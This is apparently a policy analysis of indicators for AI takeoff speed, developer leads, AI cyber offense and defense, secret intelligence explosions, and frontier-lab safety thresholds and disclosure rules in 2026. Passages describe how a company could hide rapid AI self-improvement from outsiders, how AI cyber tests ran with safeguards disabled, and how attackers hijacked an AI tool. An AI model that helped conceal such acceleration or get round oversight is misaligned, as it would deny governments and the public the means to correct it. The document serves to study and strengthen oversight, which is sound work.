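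Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded AISI's trend by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-time jump or a new, faster pace. Only six of its tasks took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the limit on how much text a model could process, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

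The harder tests of late 2026 measure success rates instead of doubling times. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building. It has stronger security than earlier ones and no weakness planted for the models to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in computing for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive had expected the test to last much longer.

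AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless called the models' progress a major step change.

The models have more room to improve on real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult class.

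All these tests measure only the attacking side. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests against active defenders, which cost more and depend on how skilled the defenders are. AISI plans to add active defenses to its simulations. It could then have one model attack and another defend, and repeat the test with larger budgets for both. If attackers won more often as budgets first grew, then less often as budgets grew further, the results would match Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. According to *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the British government has also started trying frontier models in its own cyber defense, which could show how much the models help on real networks.

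### More disclosed flaws, but few more exploited ones

Records of software flaws give some evidence of what has happened outside the tests. METR counted publicly disclosed flaws in several widely used products, including cURL (a tool for transferring data) and OpenSSL (which encrypts internet traffic).

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
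| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI clearly contributed to the increase in the two smaller projects. The records link 15 of the 36 cURL flaws to AI, and METR could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL. Only 11 percent of Firefox's entries and 1.3 percent of Microsoft's mention AI. Those shares may be too low, since not everyone reports using AI. METR also suggests that people may be spending much more on finding flaws, partly out of fear of what AI will find.

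Known exploitation of flaws has grown much less than disclosure. VulnCheck, a security company whose figures METR quotes, found 45 percent more disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more flaws that attackers were known to have used. The ratio of known exploited flaws to disclosed flaws therefore fell by about a quarter.

A rise in disclosures without a rise in exploitation may suggest that defenders are winning, but it doesn't prove it. This pattern should appear if maintainers use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and it is roughly what Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts once defenders have found most of the flaws.

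Exploitation may also lag behind disclosure, since attackers often use a flaw months or years after it becomes public. VulnCheck considers it too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up. A rough estimate of how much this delay could explain assumes that disclosures were steady until 2026 and that attackers use the same share of flaws as before. If 22 percent of newly listed exploited flaws became public in the half-year they were listed, a 45 percent rise in disclosures would produce a 10 percent rise in exploited flaws (0.22 × 45). If 50 percent did, the rise would be about 22 percent, and the lower observed figure would be evidence that attackers used a smaller share of the new flaws. VulnCheck could help settle this by grouping exploited flaws by the date they became public.

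Other data suggest that many attacks come quickly. CISO Community's *The striking collapse of the handoff window* (2026) reports that the security company Mandiant put the median time to exploit a flaw at about minus seven days in its 2025 investigations, meaning that attackers typically struck before a fix was available. That makes a long delay less plausible for the typical exploited flaw, though some flaws may still wait years. It also shows that the two counts partly cover different flaws, because attackers found many of the exploited ones themselves. Maintainers can therefore disclose thousands of others without changing the number of exploited flaws much.

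If most of the new flaws were minor, attackers would have less reason to use them. METR found that serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones, which supports this explanation. cURL does not fit it, because the low-severity share of its flaws fell from seven of nine in 2025 to 22 of 36 in 2026, and the number of more serious flaws rose from two to 14 in less than half a year. But 12 of the 15 flaws linked to AI were low-severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. A fair comparison would calculate the share of flaws exploited separately for each level of severity.

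Lists of exploited flaws also miss some exploitation, because a flaw gets listed only when someone notices an attack and reports it, and small organizations may do neither. The lists count a flaw once whether attackers use it against ten companies or ten thousand, so AI could greatly increase the number of attacks without adding an entry.

Three further measurements would help to separate these explanations:

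| Explanation | Time from disclosure to first exploit | Time to install fixes | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders are winning | Steady or longer | Shorter | Flat or falling |
| Exploitation is late | Long for many flaws | Little change | Rise later |
| The new flaws are minor | Little change for serious flaws | Little change | Flat |
| Exploitation goes unseen | Looks long because nobody noticed the first attacks | Little change | Rise without a known cause |

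Installation time is probably the most useful of the three, because it can change before losses do and shows whether defenders are benefiting from what they find. It should cover the slowest organizations as well as the typical one. Losses are harder to count, because victims often have reasons to hide them.

The evidence so far counts against an immediate explosion of attacks, but it does not show that defenders have a lasting advantage. Figures for the second half of 2026 will be a better test, because GLM-5.3, released in August, gave attackers a powerful model that nobody could monitor.

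### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Because the theft was so large and involved AI, it looks like strong evidence that AI favors attackers.

Binance's own investigation, which Futurism described in November, found that the hackers had prepared for months. They held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element was that the tool belonged to Binance, and that the other steps needed no AI.

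Both accounts could be true, but they point to different measures. If the hackers succeeded because AI made them more skilled, planners should watch capability tests. If Segal is right, they should also watch how many companies give AI tools access to money and important systems. Lohn warned in 2025 that an AI system with broad control is a valuable target.

Even if the account of it is correct, one theft is only weak evidence about whether AI favors attackers or defenders. Suppose a planner thinks a theft of this size has a 30 percent chance of happening in a given year if AI favors attackers and a 20 percent chance if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a planner who was 50 percent confident that AI favors attackers should become only 60 percent confident after the theft. Outsiders also don't know how many similar attacks failed, some perhaps because AI helped stop them.

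One huge theft can also distort a yearly total. In a count of cryptocurrency losses, $6.3 billion stolen from one company could make the year look like a turning point. The number of thefts above a fixed size, or the median loss per attack, would be steadier. A planner could still learn from the incident by checking whether other companies have made the same mistake.

### Whether cyber evidence applies to biology and war

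Researchers have much more data on cyberattacks than on biological attacks or wars between powers with advanced AI. Lohn argues that AI should also affect cyber more directly than other fields, because AI is itself a digital technology. Cyber is therefore a good place to look for early effects, but AI may not favor the same side in other fields.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model, defenders gain from growing investment on both sides if they can stop an attack at any point they fully cover and can eventually cover every point. Ground invasions can meet both conditions, because a border has a limited length and defenders usually have an advantage where forces are equal. Software may also meet them if people install the fixes.

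Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80 percent of the time. If attackers fire 10 missiles, two get through on average, and if both sides have ten times as many, 20 get through. The defender would have to surround the ship with so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way. Drone swarms are a less clear case, because defensive drones can coordinate, hover and attack several targets in turn. Evidence that AI helps defenders find every flaw in a program would not show that AI helps them stop missiles.

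Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, but their conditions look hard to meet in biology. A software company can copy a fix to millions of machines in a day, while a vaccine needs testing, manufacturing and people willing to take it. Nobody can list all possible pathogens and prepare for each one. Some measures, such as better air filtration, work against many pathogens at once, but someone has to install them building by building.

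*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) makes a more optimistic argument from history that new technology seldom moves the balance much, and applies this to the debate over AI, bioweapons and vaccines. Its evidence includes a long record of deaths in conflict with no clear trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* accepts that the missing trend is interesting but objects that deaths do not measure the balance. When attacking becomes easy, countries may avoid war because both sides fear it, so deaths could stay low even if the balance shifted a long way.

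In other fields, cyber evidence is more useful for judging how quickly institutions respond. If companies take months to install free software fixes despite clear warnings, a planner should doubt that hospitals and governments would do better with biological defenses, which are slower and more expensive. Quick installation would be weaker evidence that hospitals and governments would act quickly, because software fixes are easier to deploy. Tracking biological defense requires separate measures, such as the time from identifying a new pathogen to protecting most of a population.

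## Reading the indicators together and comparing their warning time

A staff survey can be published within weeks of the work it covers, while a count of exploited software flaws covers half a year and may still miss later attacks. The table compares the main indicators by their delay, their error and how easily they can be distorted.

| Indicator | What it measures | Delay from event to public figure | Typical error | Who could distort it | Regimes it separates |
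|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between leading developers | Size of the lead | Up to 3.5 months of internal use, then testing | About 2.5 months for one model's score | Developers who tune to benchmarks or hold models back | Long and short leads |
| Slope of the ECI | Pace of AI progress | 3.4 months for a doubling to stand out, 14 for a rise of a quarter, plus any delay before release | About 2 points around the trend for a typical record score | The same developers | Fast and slow takeoff, once the pace has changed |
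| Time horizon | Length of task AI can do | As for the gap | A factor of about 2 for one model, under 10 percent for the doubling time | Developers who train on similar tasks | Fast and slow takeoff, weakly but early |
| Outside assessment of one company | How much its progress has sped up | About four months | 1.3 to 3 around an estimate of 2 | The company, by choosing what to share | Fast and slow takeoff |
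| Staff survey | How much faster researchers think they work | Weeks | Can mistake a slowdown for a speed-up | Staff and their employer | Fast and slow takeoff, weakly |
| Diffusion lag | How long open models take to catch up | Unknown until one catches up | 4 to 8.5 months from the same data | Open developers who tune, closed ones who hold back | Easy and hard copying |
| Exploited flaws compared with disclosed ones | Whether attackers use what AI finds | At least half a year | Unknown, since many attacks go unnoticed | Attackers, and victims who stay silent | Attackers or defenders ahead |
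| Chip supply | Computing power for future models | Can change well before the lead does | Tenfold or more in what a chip yields | Smugglers and secretive buyers | Growing and shrinking leads |

The quickest figures tend to be the easiest to distort. Companies can also mislead by withholding figures. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish their test results when they are strong and leave them out when they are weak, so a planner should record which figures a company has stopped publishing.

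Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch the slope of time horizons more than their current value, and the same applies to leads. If a fault in the index made every Chinese score two points too high, the measured American lead would be too short, but an analyst could still see whether it was growing. But it takes several models to establish a trend, which reduces warning time.

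### How a five-month delay covers fifteen months of progress

Suppose a company's staff start using a new model on 1 January, the company releases it on 1 April, and outside testers publish their results on 1 June. If research has become three times faster, the company gains 42 ECI points a year instead of 14. In the five months before the results appear, it moves 17.5 points beyond the published score instead of about 6. For comparison, Epoch AI puts GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 about 8 points apart.

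That is the delay for one score, but an analyst also needs about 1.7 months of faster progress to tell a tripled pace from noise. The public would therefore recognize the new pace nearly seven months after it began, when the company had made as much progress as it used to make in 20 months.

Real delays have been almost this long. METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but the public learned of this only on 5 November, 113 days later. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, as METR estimated, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it would previously have made in more than seven months.

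Direct access to company data can shorten the delay. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days before its release and asked whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the model was in development. METR's summary appeared in the system card, the document that Anthropic publishes with a model. In the example, testing and reporting this way would remove the two months of delay after release but not the three months before it.

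METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did not depend on releases at all. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about their pace of progress. METR designed the exercise to repeat at intervals. How much time such access saves depends on the length of the interval:

| Arrangement | Average wait for data | Testing and publication | Total delay | Former progress at triple speed |
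|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests after release | 3 months | 2 months | 5 months | 15 months |
| Tests before release, results on release day | 3 months | None | 3 months | 9 months |
| Assessment of internal models every six months | 3 months | 2 months | 5 months | 15 months |
| Monthly figures sent privately to a government | Half a month | Half a month | 1 month | 3 months |

An assessment every six months gives no earlier warning, on average, than waiting for a release, because an acceleration that begins just after one assessment goes undetected until the next. Its advantage is that it covers models the company never releases. For earlier warning, the company would have to report continuously, and the figures would probably have to be simple ones it already collects, such as how much computing its research agents use.

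Evaluators' access to companies also leaves gaps. Participants in METR's pilot could withdraw without anyone announcing it, so a reader can't tell a company that left from one that never took part. A company would be most tempted to leave when its results looked worst. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

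Early access can also mislead testers, because a model changes before release. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Claude Mythos Preview from a much stronger version that partners received in April. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills, so testers who saw only the early version would have underestimated what the company would soon have.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Notes newsletter, proposes shortening the three months of internal-only use. It argues that holding a model back from the public while staff use it to build the next one leaves society less time to understand the technology. For models close to fully automating AI research, it favors having companies release them before using them for any research. It concedes that early release could raise the short-term risk of misuse and would help rivals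 catch up.

### What a lead is worth when everyone accelerates

If progress triples in speed, a four-month lead equals twelve months of progress at the old rate, but only if the lead remains four months long. In his original argument, Kokotajlo assumed that a leader could preserve its lead in calendar time. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains why that is harder than it seems.

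Kokotajlo had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. The lead in ideas is the number of discoveries the leader has and the follower lacks, while the lead in time is how long the follower needs to make those discoveries. He compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. Rival projects behave like this if each relies entirely on its own discoveries.

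If 90 percent of the leading AI developer's new ideas come from public research, both the leader and its follower are speeding up mainly because of research they can both use. The capability gap between them grows only a little. Since both are now progressing much faster, the follower takes far less time to reach the leader's current level.

The ECI gives a way to put numbers on this. At 14 points a year, a four-month lead is 4.7 points. Suppose both companies speed up to 42 points a year. The shared part of the speed-up, which comes from published methods and models that anyone can buy, reaches both at the same moment. The private part reaches the follower four months after the leader. If *L* is the old lead, *k* the speed-up and *s* the shared part of it, then

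new lead = *L* × (1 + (1 − *s*) × (*k* − 1)) / *k*

| Shared part of the speed-up | Gap in points | Lead in calendar time | Worth in months of former progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 4 months | 12 |
| 50 percent | 9.3 | 2.7 months | 8 |
| 90 percent | 5.6 | 1.6 months | 4.8 |
| All | 4.7 | 1.3 months | 4 |

A fully shared speed-up leaves the leader as far ahead in capability as before but cuts its lead time to a third. A company that needs two months for safety tests has enough time if half of the speed-up is shared, but not if 90 percent is. If AI also makes the tests three times faster, even the shortest lead in the table is long enough.

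A planner who wants to multiply lead by speed therefore needs to know where the speed comes from. If it comes mostly from a company's own unreleased models, only that company benefits until it releases them. Releasing them gives rivals part of the same speedup, which is why *Beware delaying public deployment* lists help to rivals as plausibly the largest downside of early release.

After the correction, Kokotajlo still considered a decisive advantage possible. Kokotajlo thought it would probably be enough for one company to do about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A commenter added that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research does, which would help a leader keep its ideas secret. Kokotajlo agreed that this would make a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, but was unsure whether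 it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

### How much a second signal adds

In the earlier example, a signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 left 18 fast worlds and 14 slow ones, which raised the probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 56 percent. Suppose a second signal also appears in 60 percent of fast worlds and 20 percent of slow ones. If it is independent of the first within each kind of world, it appears in 10.8 of the 18 fast worlds and 2.8 of the 14 slow ones, so seeing both signals raises the probability to 79 percent.

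If both signals come from the same benchmarks, the second is likely to follow the first whether takeoff is fast or slow, say in 90 percent of the remaining fast worlds and 80 percent of the slow ones. That leaves 16.2 fast worlds and 11.2 slow ones, so the probability of fast takeoff is 59 percent. The second signal still has a likelihood ratio of 3 alone, but after the first its ratio is only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. A planner who treated the two as independent would be 20 percentage points too confident in fast takeoff.

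AI indicators often overlap like this. Todd noticed that METR's time horizons correlate with scores on Anthropic's private index, probably because both draw heavily on programming by agents. He used the correlation to estimate that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent time horizon of about 40 hours, longer than any task in METR's set. The estimate helps readers interpret the model's index score but can't confirm it, because Todd derived the estimate from that score.

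One error can also produce several apparent signals. If Epoch AI overestimated the best American closed model's score by four points, three rows of the table would change: the frontier would seem to accelerate, the American lead over China to grow, and the diffusion lag to lengthen.

Commentary also repeats the same evidence. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic was consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. But METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's index, so the estimate and Anthropic's statements partly share a source.

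A simple safeguard is to group indicators by the data behind them and count each group roughly once. Public benchmark scores would form one group, companies' reports about their staff a second, chip purchases and electricity use a third, and events outside the companies, such as attacks and scientific discoveries, a fourth. The groups are not fully independent, but training a model on benchmark questions can inflate its scores without changing the company's electricity use much.

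### Three combinations that seem to conflict

Suppose open-weight models are four months behind the best public model, while the leading company's internal model is three months ahead of its public one. Open models are then seven months behind the frontier. The four-month gap is the relevant one for someone defending hospitals against criminals, and it shows that capabilities are spreading quickly. A government worried about one company gaining too much power would care more about the three-month internal lead, especially if it is growing.

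This combination suggests preparing for both dangers, since quick copying of released models does not constrain an unreleased one. Toner and colleagues warn that automated research could widen the gap between internal and public models, and that policies that assume little difference between open and closed models could then fail. The diffusion lag can't show that widening by itself, because it is measured only from when a closed model's scores become public.

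In another combination, companies report a large speed-up but the pace of progress does not change. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Yet the public frontier gained 16 or 17 ECI points between October 2025 and October 2026, close to its earlier pace. The mismatch could be explained by low-value code, a shortage of chips, or ideas getting harder to find.

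Another explanation is that the acceleration is real but not yet visible, which becomes less plausible the longer no change appears. If the pace of progress doubled, the change should stand out in scores after 3.4 months, or between eight and nine months once the five-month delay is added. A planner who has seen no change after nine months can largely rule out a doubling across the frontier, unless companies have started holding models back for longer. A rise of a quarter could stay hidden for 19 months. Until then, small preparations make sense, such as asking companies for better data, but the reports alone are a poor reason for an emergency programme.

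The third combination is rising cyber capability with little growth in exploitation, which was roughly the situation in the first half of 2026. During the diffusion lag, while only closed models have a skill, their developers' monitoring may keep attacks rare. That would be a success for access controls, but little evidence of whether defenders could cope without them.

The release of GLM-5.3's weights in August is therefore a natural test. If exploitation stays flat for the first year that criminals can run such a model privately, planners should become more confident that defenders are fixing flaws fast enough. If it starts climbing some months after the release, exploitation probably stayed flat earlier because the models were closed, and the diffusion lag becomes the main measure of how long such a flat period can last. Until then, a government would be wise to keep paying for faster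 fixes and avoid announcing that AI favors defenders.

### The silent intelligence explosion

Every indicator based on released models fails if a company accelerates in secret. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, describes a "silent intelligence explosion" in which AI has only modest effects on the world until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very quickly. Society then suddenly faces superintelligence. The essay contrasts this with two other paths, one on which AI first transforms the economy and one on which it first changes how people find information and make decisions. On both, institutions get practice with powerful AI before an explosion begins.

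Forethought doubts that the silent path should dominate planning, because technology rarely advances in large jumps and the AI of 2025 already seemed nearly able to cause major changes. AI's visible effects on mathematics and software in 2026 support that view. But an acceleration could still be secret. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and what happens there can stay hidden however active the public market is.

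If a company moves at ten times its old pace for four months, it makes more than three years' worth of progress. Public scores normally appear after a five-month delay, so the episode ends a month before a score would appear.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, which its author calls somewhat speculative, considers how a company could hide an intelligence explosion. It suggests that a small group of researchers could direct thousands of AI workers, which can't leave the building or talk to journalists. The company can also read everything these workers write and erase their memories. It might want secrecy to avoid alarming its government or spurring on its rivals. The author considers a secret explosion somewhat unlikely, because companies need investors and customers, but plausible enough to worry about.

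Computing power is the hardest thing to conceal. Satellites can photograph a data center, and its electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips it can run. But the company would build most of its data centers before the acceleration, and a data center looks the same from above whether its chips serve customers or run research agents. An analyst could try to estimate how many chips are used for research by subtracting the number customers need from the total. If a company has a million chips and its customers need about 600,000, some 400,000 are left for research. But if the company secretly made its public models run on a third as many chips, customers would need only 200,000, and research could double its share to 800,000 without changing any figure outsiders can see.

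Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of how companies use their computing power, and possibly publish only industry-wide totals. A sharp rise in the share of computing power going to internal AI agents would be a much better indicator than the size of data centers.

Hiring is a weaker sign because it changes slowly. Toner and colleagues point out that AI could sideline researchers before a company changed whom it hires or dismisses. A company that wanted to avoid notice could move those researchers to other projects. Even mass layoffs would be ambiguous, since companies also cut staff to save money.

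Delayed releases could show that a company values its best model more as a researcher than as a product, but delays also have ordinary causes. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that developers offered several models only to selected users in early 2026, and that American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models. A secretive company could also claim that its new model still had faults to fix. The public should ask whether staff kept using the model during the delay.

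If a company keeps to its usual release schedule, an acceleration should make each new model a bigger improvement over the last. With a release every three months, the typical improvement would grow from 3.5 ECI points at the old pace to 10.5 at triple that pace. The company could hide this by selling weaker versions, and in an explosion lasting only a few months there might be just one release to examine.

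Employees could raise the alarm, but *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* doubts that an unsupported claim that research had sped up would convince people who hear such claims all the time. Commenters on the essay suggested that a whistleblower would need logs of the AI at work or a large set of internal documents, and worried that a company could spread false leaks so that nobody would believe a real one.

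Weak signs can add up to stronger evidence. Suppose a planner gives a secret acceleration a 5 percent probability and then sees an unexplained surplus of chips, longer delays before release and a fall in hiring, with likelihood ratios of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2. If the signs are independent, the probability rises to 11 percent. It rises less if one ordinary cause, such as a shortage of money for new products, could explain both the delays and the hiring. By the earlier rule for weighing false alarms against misses, an 11 percent probability justifies any action for which a miss would be more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. A confidential request for the company's compute records probably meets that test, while an emergency national project probably doesn't.

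## Who would act on the indicators

A confidential request for a company's compute records is useful only if some official has the power to make it, understands the answer and can act on it. At the end of 2026, different people had each of these abilities.

| Actor | What it can see | What it may do | What obliges it to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Their own unreleased models, staff, chips and incidents | Delay, restrict or withdraw a model, or slow their research | Their own policies, which they can rewrite, and some disclosure laws |
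| National testing institutes | Released models, and unreleased ones that companies share | Test models, advise ministers, publish results | Instructions from their governments |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign developers, chip smuggling, theft | Warn national leaders | Instructions from their governments |
| Regulators | Whatever the law makes companies report | Demand documents, fine companies, and in the EU restrict a model | Statutes that leave them wide discretion |
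| Legislatures | Public evidence and testimony | Summon witnesses, pass laws | Little except voters |

AI developers see the most, because research speed-ups, hidden leads and incidents all appear first inside their companies. The American and British testing institutes, CAISI and AISI, rely on developers' cooperation to see a closed model before its release. American intelligence agencies may spy on a Chinese developer, but the law limits what they may collect on American companies, so they are better placed to estimate the lead over China than to notice research accelerating at an American developer.

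Sullivan and Feldman would still have these agencies update the odds of each of their eight worlds. The National Security Council, which coordinates American security policy, would test current policies against all eight, and the government would have a plan ready to execute for each. But their proposal doesn't specify what value of any indicator should trigger a switch from one plan to another. The agencies would also need data they cannot easily collect. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based on interviews with national security leaders, argues that governments need better information from AI developers, much as Cold War strategists needed it from nuclear scientists.

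### The companies' thresholds

Each of the three leading American developers has a safety framework that sets out which capabilities the developer would treat as dangerous and how it would respond. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), these voluntary documents became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The discussion below refers to Anthropic's July 2026 framework, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

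| Company | AI research threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, and looks likely to accelerate further | None |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | AI automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws by itself |
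| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | AI builds working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past, or could do the work of any Google team that improves AI at similar cost | AI helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |

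OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a model it rates High. For models rated Critical, it promises safeguards during development and says it will halt development until it has specified them. It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. A group of senior staff assesses each model and makes a recommendation, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definite proof that the model could automate a whole attack.

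One of OpenAI's two Critical tests for research would give a late warning. A company that moved at five times its 2024 pace for three months would make what used to be fifteen months of progress before anyone could say that the pace had lasted. The other test, a superhuman research agent, might give an earlier warning, but the framework does not specify how to recognize one.

Google DeepMind adds alert thresholds, which are test results meant to give notice before a model reaches the dangerous level. Once a model reaches that level, the company promises not to release it generally without a reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable. For its research thresholds, this review also covers large-scale internal use. Internal safety councils approve the response. Since "substantially faster" has no numerical definition, two council members could accept the same measurement and still disagree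 about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does give a number, a doubling in the pace of progress, which it defines as two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each used to improve threefold a year, effective compute grew ninefold a year, and a doubled pace would mean annual growth of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. To count as a doubling, the new pace must be twice the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be twice the pace Anthropic would now expect without that help.

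### How Anthropic's threshold changed during 2026

At the start of the year, Anthropic also had a lower research threshold, for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The model had scored close to the maximum on most of the relevant tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

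Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the lower threshold. It also gave up its promise that, whatever its rivals did, it would stop training or deploying models whenever it lacked the required safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic then reworded the remaining threshold twice. In April it clarified that the pace of progress had to double, because some readers thought doubling researchers' productivity would be enough. In July it ruled out cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose research gets harder, so that people alone would gain only 7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and AI raises this to the usual 14. AI has doubled the pace, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than usual. Anthropic wanted the threshold to mark the start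 of dramatic self-improvement, and wrote that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced the change through three versions of the company's filing to go public. In the version of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify an acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and warned that it might soon meet the threshold. It also said in that version that it might rewrite the policy (Ghosts in the Machine, *Anthropic*, 2026). On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models.

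The day before, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. Acting on a forecast makes an earlier warning possible, but a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

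Even this warning may have come late, if the July models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against that view. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned of the decision from a document written for investors, who can sue over misleading statements in it.

### What crossing the threshold changed

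Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research and systematic tests of how its models behave. Anthropic would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats from employees or AI systems. It finished some of the plan before the declaration. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that by 6 October Anthropic had met its goal of finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all its outside bounty hunters combined. It had also launched the security research projects by April.

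The clearest new duty is to get outside review when a risk report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out important evidence. At least one independent reviewer must then receive a nearly complete version, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. METR had already done much of this voluntarily. Under the policy, crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to slow down.

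It does require a delay in two situations. The first depends on the size of Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic must make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development as needed until it can do so, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This promise is unlikely to take effect, because the best public evidence puts OpenAI within weeks of Anthropic, and sometimes ahead. The second situation is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

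Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, give final approval to each risk report and the resulting plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, receive the report afterwards. Their approval is needed only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway.

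These decision-makers also face commercial pressure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and that it will not slow the frontier on its own. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion from investors nine days after declaring the threshold met. This pressure is a good reason for someone else to check the decision-makers' figures, though it doesn't show that they judged wrongly.

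### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act both require reports from frontier developers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU act's Code of Practice, a detailed guide to compliance. At the federal level, the United States has a voluntary arrangement and several proposals.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the government receives | Regular figures on research speed-up |
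|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A safety framework, reports on new models, summaries of risk from internal use, reports of critical incidents | Not required |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Risk assessments, a report on each model, forecasts of when models will reach new risk levels, reports of serious incidents | Not required, though the Code lists automated AI research among the capabilities to consider |
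| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Access to top models up to 30 days before release | Not required |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Evaluators working inside AI companies | Evaluators could collect them |

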